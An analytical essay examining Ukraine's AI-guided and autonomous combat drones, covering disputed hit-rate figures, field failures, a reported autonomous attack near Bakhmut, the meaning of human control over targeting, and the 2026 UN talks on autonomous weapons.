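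Later reports make it doubtful that Ukraine got close to a million. In November 2025 Pavlov and Hunder wrote of dozens of systems, some installed in thousands of drones. One of the larger known orders that year was a Pentagon-funded contract with the software firm Auterion for 33,000 kits, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI drone kits under US defense deal*. That was ten times the company's previous deliveries, but about 3% of a million.

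When the ministry announced the September trial, it said that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but it didn't give the starting figure. Without that figure, readers can't work out what share of drone strikes used AI guidance. Ukrainian drones of all kinds hit more than 800,000 targets between January and late June, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026), or roughly 140,000 a month. A rise from 100 AI-guided strikes a month to 1,000 would leave them under 1% of that total, while a rise from 5,000 to 50,000 would make them more than a third.

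A large increase in guided strikes would not prove that guidance makes each drone more accurate, because these strikes would also increase if units fitted it to more drones. In June, Danylo Tsvyok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, was asked how he would measure AI's contribution. He replied, "We are currently working on this with the relevant units" (LB.ua, *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*).

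The ministry says that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use against enemy targets, that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and that soldiers can choose from 46 AI products on Brave1 Market. Odessa Journal's *From battlefield to algorithms* adds that developers have registered more than 300 such projects with Brave1. If the catalogue and registration counts use the same definition of AI, only about one project in seven has reached the catalogue. Brave1 funds early work, so this low share doesn't mean the programme is failing, but the number of registered projects is a poor guide to what soldiers can get. The official goal is to put machine vision and AI on every front-line drone.

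On 10 June 2026 a Brave1 representative told Japan's Kyodo News that Ukraine would widen its use of AI drones by the end of the year, adding models that navigate entirely by themselves. VOI's *Ukraine Expands Use of Autonomous AI Drones Against Russia* carried the story in English. In a fuller Thai version on the news site RYT9, the representative describes a drone that takes off, patrols, finds and identifies a target and carries out its mission without the pilot touching the controls, although a person still gives final approval. The representative set no target for the number of drones or units, so almost any increase would fulfil the plan.

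The representative's example was an interceptor that had destroyed an attack drone in the Kharkiv region. Autonomy seems to have advanced fastest in air defence. In autumn 2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the guidance company The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors still had no AI. According to РБК-Україна, Fedorov, then defence minister, announced in June 2026 that interceptors using a Brave1 participant's technology brought down Shaheds autonomously.

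### The published hit rates

The best-known figure also comes from Azhnyuk, who told the Kyiv Independent that his company's modules had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20% to 80% in preliminary results from one brigade. If so, the brigade went from using an average of five drones per hit to 1.25. The modules cost about $70 each, so even a far smaller improvement could be worth paying for. But Azhnyuk sells the modules, and he did not say how the brigade measured the hit rate.

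Hit rates could differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per launch or per lock. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 before the pilot can lock onto anything, and hits with 40 of the rest. Its hit rate is 40% per launch but 80% per lock. Both are accurate, but sellers have an incentive to quote the higher figure.

Breaking Defense gives a similar advantage, with AI-assisted drones three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by the drone writer David Hambling, reports a claimed hit rate of 80% but describes human pilots as still superior. This could be consistent with Azhnyuk's comparison if its 20% figure came from average crews under heavy jamming and Hambling meant skilled pilots with a good link.

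The most believable figure comes from a user, Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant near Pokrovsk. He told DW (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026) that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, had hit more than 50% of its targets in his area after a poor start. He has no obvious reason to flatter the manufacturer, and he volunteered the poor start. DW does not connect either Helsing drone with Brave1.

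A Russian Telegram channel has credited another partly AI-run drone, the Hornet, with a success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. That figure may be too high, because Russian observers mostly see the drones that arrive and have little way of counting those that crashed on the way.

Some percentages that look like hit rates measure something else. In Tsvyok's interview, LB.ua noted Fedorov's claim that a Brave1 participant's system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions, which describes how much of the work the software does. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives interceptors "success rates as high as 95% with AI assistance", which describes how often the drone succeeds. A system could score well on one measure and badly on the other. When Merlin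 Hipp of the German firm Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that his model identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, the figure was a confidence score that the software assigns to its own guesses.

### What goes wrong

Soldiers' accounts are more mixed than the official ones. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones had regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He thought fixing this was a matter of time, "but our training models are not good right now". This weakness is less of a problem for terminal guidance, where the pilot finds the target, than for drones that have to search for targets themselves.

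A DW reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk fly an HX-2 on a day they had chosen for its good weather. The crew had trouble connecting with the ground station, and then the motor failed to start on the first attempt. After takeoff, clouds came over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew gave up. They hit a truck on a later flight, in better weather. The commander said the drone can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed and, like most drones, remains vulnerable to jamming. Helsing said too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

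Many of the difficulties come from the camera. A National Guard programmer with the call sign Jack told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels across. Better cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive, and crews lose drones constantly. A more capable model also needs a heavier computer that uses more power, which reduces the drone's range or the explosives it can carry. Snow can cause errors if the model wasn't trained on images of it, and so can deliberate disguise. After Ukraine's Spiderweb operation against Russian airfields in June 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them, apparently to make them look less like the training images.

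Software trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras can tell a tank from a person, Bondar told the Kyiv Independent, but developers had not solved the more serious problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

Some of these complaints may already be out of date. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A year later the military newsletter Trench Art argued that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone units. An October 2026 report by Radio Svoboda quotes someone praising software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it, perhaps before the operator has noticed it. That is close to what the Unmanned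 Systems officer said his drones could not do reliably. His tests may have used different software or harder conditions, but this can't be checked without published results.

### The reported attack near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any operator, searched for targets and attacked what they found. This would go well beyond terminal guidance. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators then inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck".

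The test would be the first known case of fully autonomous weapons killing soldiers, but UNITED24 Media calls the engineer's statements the only evidence, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The drones sent back no video. Inspection flights over one of the most heavily fought-over places on the front could show damage but could not by themselves show what had caused it. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons of this kind leave investigators little evidence.

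The story is still plausible. Azhnyuk said in 2025 that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, and that mass deployment was the hard part. Sending ten drones into an area where everyone is presumed to be an enemy would be such a demonstration, and the software would not need to tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones. Neither UNITED24 Media nor Small Wars Journal connects the attack with Brave1.

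Wreckage from a Russian Molniya drone may be physical evidence of autonomous targeting. LB.ua reported that the drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed it had used AI to choose its own target.

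## The dispute over human control of weapons that use AI

Ukrainian officials say that a person decides on every strike. Brave1's representative told Kyodo News in June 2026 that a person would give final approval even when a drone flies its whole mission alone, and the defence ministry's inspector general has said that the operator makes the decision. Neither specified when the operator has to decide, how well the operator must be able to see the target, or whether there must still be a way to call off the attack. Most of the dispute over Ukraine's AI weapons is about these details, and Ukraine does not appear to have published a rule that settles them.

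### What rules Ukraine has

In August 2026, UNITED24 Media reported that the defence ministry currently bans fully autonomous operation and that a person has to check the target in the "final stages of interception". But it also reported in the same article that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI.

The article does not cite a document that sets out the ban. Both statements could be true if the ministry has given units an unpublished instruction, or one that covers only interceptor drones, as the word "interception" may suggest. The second statement has some outside support. *Guidelines & Key Issues*, a booklet on the laws of war that the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call published for Ukraine's forces, lists the lack of clear regulations on unmanned systems as a legal risk for the army.

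An unpublished ban could still work, since soldiers follow many orders that the public never sees. But nobody outside the ministry can check how the ban defines "fully autonomous" or who can grant an exception. Taken literally, a duty to verify the target in the final stages would rule out ordinary terminal guidance whenever jamming cuts the video, because the pilot could no longer see the target. If the duty covers strike drones at all, the ministry presumably accepts the pilot's look at the target before lock-on as verification. The reported attack near Bakhmut dates from mid-2024 and may predate the current rules, so it would not necessarily have broken them.

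Brave1's "ethical principles" are even harder to identify. The phrase comes from The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*, an approving essay which reports that Brave1 assesses every project for compliance with Ukrainian law, the laws of war and NATO-compatible standards, with ethicists among the reviewers. The essay quotes none of the principles, and the Innovation Development Fund's published summary of its defence review lists no ethical criterion. The essay is also unreliable on how Brave1 works, since it puts the number of funded projects at "more than 70" by early 2025, although the Fund signed 289 contracts in 2024 alone. Reviewers may well check legality in private, but there is no published text against which to judge their decisions.

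A draft of the *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation schedules an ethics and law working group on defence AI for December 2027. The group is supposed to develop recommendations, and commanders and operators are to get training in the ethical use of AI by the same date. The plan's special funding programme for defence AI and its "Defence AI Factory", which is meant to support companies building the systems, are both due a year earlier.

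### The September trial, function by function

Ukraine's military has had a doctrine on unmanned systems since January 2024. Geneva Call reproduces the doctrine's definition of an unmanned system, which covers equipment that performs tasks autonomously, remotely or according to a pre-set plan. This definition is too broad to clarify the dispute over human control, because it covers both a drone flown by hand and a drone that searches for targets by itself.

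The booklet's next definition is more useful, though Geneva Call does not credit it to the doctrine and may have written it itself. The booklet defines an autonomous unmanned system as one that, once activated, "can independently perform critical functions" without further human intervention. These functions are detecting, identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The September 2026 trial of automatic guidance can be checked against each one.

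| Function | What the public accounts describe | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The drone had to "detect and acquire" a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres | Unclear, since the pilot may have spotted it first |
| Identification | The target was a light armoured vehicle on a test range | Unclear, and the accounts mention no civilian or friendly vehicles to tell it from |
| Selection | The operator decides whether to activate the autonomous mode | Unclear |
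| Engagement | The drone hit the vehicle while the pilot's hands were off the controls | The software |

*Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy, relays Brave1's assurance that the operator still decides whether to activate the autonomous mode, and concludes that the drones are not free to decide whom or what to attack. The assurance doesn't quite support that conclusion. A pilot could mark a particular truck and then activate the mode, or activate it over a field and let the software lock onto the first truck it recognises. Brave1's statement is true in both cases, but in the second the software chooses the target.

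Ukrainian readers could easily have formed the second impression. The news site Головне в Україні headlined its report of the same trial "Drones with AI find and destroy targets themselves".

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration that reporters watched by The Fourth Law, Yaroslav Azhnyuk's guidance company. A test pilot picked out an old car that a colleague was driving down a dirt road, then let go of the stick once the drone had locked on. A person selected the target, and the software did only the last part of engaging it. Brave1 could have answered the question with one similar sentence about its own trial.

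Even then, the word "can" in the definition would leave some doubt. Azhnyuk told NPR that the same kind of image-recognition software lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one autonomously. A drone with all of those modes installed would arguably count as an autonomous system even when a pilot picks the target. A definition based on how crews use the drone would be easier to accept but much harder to verify, because inspectors can examine software more easily than crews' habits.

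### How long the software is in charge

A drone that locks onto its target at 500 metres takes about 18 seconds to reach it, assuming it flies at 100 km/h. In that time, a vehicle driving at 30 km/h travels 150 metres, far enough to reach a checkpoint or a group of people. The pilot whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 could place his marker two or three kilometres away, which at the same drone speed leaves between 72 and 108 seconds.

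In 18 seconds, a pilot with a working video link has time to notice a mistake and break off the attack, if the system allows it. Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can do nothing. So even if a human still makes the last decision, better guidance tends to lengthen the time between that decision and the explosion.

The best case for treating terminal guidance as an ordinary weapon is that armies have accepted such gaps for a century. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell, and nobody argues that the shell is out of human control. The comparison seems right up to a point, but a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while a guided drone follows whatever its software identifies as the target. If a truck passes behind a bus and the software starts tracking the bus, the drone may hit the bus even though the pilot carefully chose the truck at 500 metres.

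Geneva Call recommends that crews cancel an attack by any unmanned system as soon as it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It also recommends that an autonomous system that loses communication switch to a safe mode by returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. Terminal guidance conflicts with this second recommendation because it is designed to continue the attack after the link drops.

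If the pilots chose the vehicle in September, and the drones had no other mode, the drones therefore fall outside the definition and the safe-mode recommendation does not apply to them. If the software chose it, a drone that followed the recommendation would have to abort when its buyers most want it to work. The booklet is guidance, not Ukrainian law. Its pre-launch checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision on engagement, but a superior commander can authorise a launch with points unconfirmed.

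### Necessity, and where it stops

Ukraine mainly argues that it has little choice, because its drones have to work under Russian jamming and it is short of soldiers at the front. KiprInform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage* (2026) carries a Reuters interview in which the head of the defence ministry's AI centre also argues that drones have already shortened the time it takes to plan and carry out a strike, and that AI will shorten it further.

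These reasons justify different degrees of autonomy. Jamming is a reason to let software fly a drone the last few hundred metres to a target that a person has chosen. It is a weaker reason to let software choose the target, although otherwise a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen anything is wasted. The shortage of soldiers is a reason for more autonomy, because terminal guidance still requires one pilot for each drone. To save people, one operator has to handle several drones, and crews with Swarmer's software usually fly three to eight at once. If eight drones began an 18-second final approach together, the operator would have a little over two seconds for each. The operator could still approve every strike, but without much thought.

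Supporters also point to Russia. The Cairo Review argues that a ban on military AI is unrealistic because Russia and other authoritarian states are unlikely to stop, and that democracies which stay out of the field will leave it to governments with fewer scruples. This argument is hard to rebut when the proposal is a one-sided ban, but it is weaker against a specific limit, such as requiring a person to choose the target wherever civilians may be present. Ukraine could observe that limit and still use terminal guidance along most of the front.

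### Azhnyuk's defence

Azhnyuk told NPR that worry about destructive tools is as old as fire and steel, and that "in the end, it's the human that decides how to use that tool". He compared his drones to calculators and said they were no more likely to rise up than a warehouse full of artillery shells. His test chief said that humans select the target.

Azhnyuk is surely right that a small computer that recognises tanks will not revolt, but few serious critics of these weapons expect it to. They worry that the software will mistake a civilian van for a military one, or a man surrendering for a man attacking, and his argument doesn't address those errors. His point about human choice is stronger, but it holds only when crews use the drones as his test pilot did, not when they switch on the autonomous target selection that he listed among the technology's uses. He also has a business to protect,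 which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to want the same assurance from the units that fly his drones.

### Do operators simply agree with the machine?

Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the human in the loop is an illusion. He told UNITED24 Media that the idea was "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He said that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and it is right, but that nothing changes when an operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

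That leaves out the two cases that would put the most pressure on operators to agree with the software. An operator who wrongly overrules it has let a real target escape and will have to explain why, while one who wrongly goes along with it can at least blame the software. If commanders judge operators this way, agreeing is the safe option whatever the operator sees on the screen. Ukraine's e-points system may add to this pressure, because a unit earns points for confirmed hits but none for rightly deciding not to strike.

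The argument that operators defer to a machine's suggestions applies to some drones much more than others. With basic terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target first, so there is no suggestion to defer to. The argument does apply to systems that propose a target and wait for approval, such as Helsing's HX-2, and to software that draws a box around something the operator hasn't noticed yet. Even then, some Ukrainian crews are sceptical of their equipment. One Unmanned Systems officer complained that AI-assisted drones missed targets his pilots could see.

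Hoskins offers a scenario but no measurements. The ministry could count how often operators reject a target the software proposes, and how often they are right to reject it. If operators almost never rejected targets, even though the software was known to make mistakes, that would be good evidence for his view. Without such numbers, it seems reasonable to expect operators to defer to the software to some extent, and to defer more as it improves and they get busier.

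Hoskins does not conclude that Ukraine should give up the technology. He said a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. If he is right on both counts, official promises of human approval do more to reassure the public than to limit how the weapons are used.

### The Red Cross and the case for limits

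The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to write clearer rules. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told UNITED24 Media, "There's a need, clearly, for clarity." According to The Cairo Review, the Committee warned in March 2025 that without limits, autonomous weapons could cross a moral and legal threshold, possibly irreversibly.

Several governments gave the usual reply in Geneva in November, which is that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapons they use. Geneva Call agrees that autonomy does not remove anyone's legal responsibility, and says a court could punish operators, commanders and others who assist a violation. But it also acknowledges in its booklet that current treaties do not explicitly divide responsibility between operators, commanders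 and manufacturers. If a drone's tracker switches from a truck to a bus, the operator may have chosen a lawful target and the commander approved a lawful mission, while the programmer was far away. The general principles forbid the result but do not make clear who is responsible for it.

Geneva Call proposes limits that illustrate what more specific rules might look like. It says crews should keep autonomous systems out of densely populated areas, except in cases of imperative military necessity such as defence against an attack. They should prefer places where they know how many civilians are present, can watch continuously and can step in. Geneva Call also calls for a legal review of each system before combat.

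An army could follow most of these requirements. Interceptors that chase Shahed drones would benefit from the exception for defence, though falling debris can still hit people. Empty stretches of the front would often meet the condition on civilian numbers. The requirement that a human be able to step in is harder to meet, because jamming takes that ability away and is the reason Ukraine wants the software.

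### Spread and escalation

President Zelenskyy has warned the UN that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR. That would go well beyond a drone finishing its flight. The head of the defence ministry's AI centre described a similar prospect to Reuters, with a single network overseeing the whole battlefield and proposing solutions, and a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. Ukraine is working towards part of this itself, as the Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft plan includes a system of AI agents to support commanders' decisions by December 2028.

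The escalation argument is that each side speeds up because the other does, until human approval is the slowest remaining step and therefore the next to be removed, even if no one wants that outcome. Ukraine's officials can reply that Russia is already in the race, and wreckage from a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia supports this. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module on general sale, in the drone. The object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable.

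The same detail shows why this technology will be difficult to contain, since anyone who recovers such a drone has both the parts list and the program. Russia can presumably learn as much from Ukrainian drones, which crash behind its lines every day. Ukraine also wants to sell abroad, and the draft plan calls for a "flexible export control regime" by December 2028, including a system for licensing and customs clearance. The Cairo Review recommends both licensing and checks on how foreign buyers use what they get, but the plan's entry on defence exports does not mention such checks.

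### Ukraine at the UN, and the talks in Geneva

Ukraine told the UN much the same in a 2025 submission on military AI. The key risks it named included an arms race leading to fully autonomous weapons, excessive reliance on AI, hasty use of software that identifies targets badly, and the lack of a multilateral framework to control the spread of such weapons. Ukraine also expressed support for several international texts, including the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and noted that it had co-sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions on AI adopted by then.

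None of this commits Ukraine to a treaty. The submission does not mention how Ukraine voted on the Assembly's separate resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the co-sponsorships do not show its position on them.

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. For three years an expert group worked under a mandate, set out in the UN's *Final report* (2025), to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its own final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a UN transcript. The next step was the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November.

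A clear majority there initially backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen gave a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

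Conference president Julien Thoni said that states would work on the instrument over the next two years and sort out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow with conditions (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). States have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself, which is a step forward on paper. But campaigners are more convincing when they call the result watered down, because the instrument may not bind anyone and any single state can still stop it.

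Reports differ on who was to blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible for weakening the text. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were seeking a compromise, although Washington did not want a binding treaty either.

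The same summary lists Ukraine among the European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This account is second-hand and rather imprecise. Bot Mutiny also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law, so "willingness" evidently covered a range of views. The summary is therefore weak evidence that Ukraine had agreed to binding limits on drones it is using now.

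Such limits might not apply to most of those drones anyway. If a treaty used a definition like Geneva Call's and applied it to how crews actually fly, it would not cover a drone with terminal guidance whose pilot picks the target. It would affect drones that search an area and select targets themselves, and Ukraine's data platform already trains models for such drones. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia has no veto. Ukraine could publish the ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation, if there is one, without waiting for either process.
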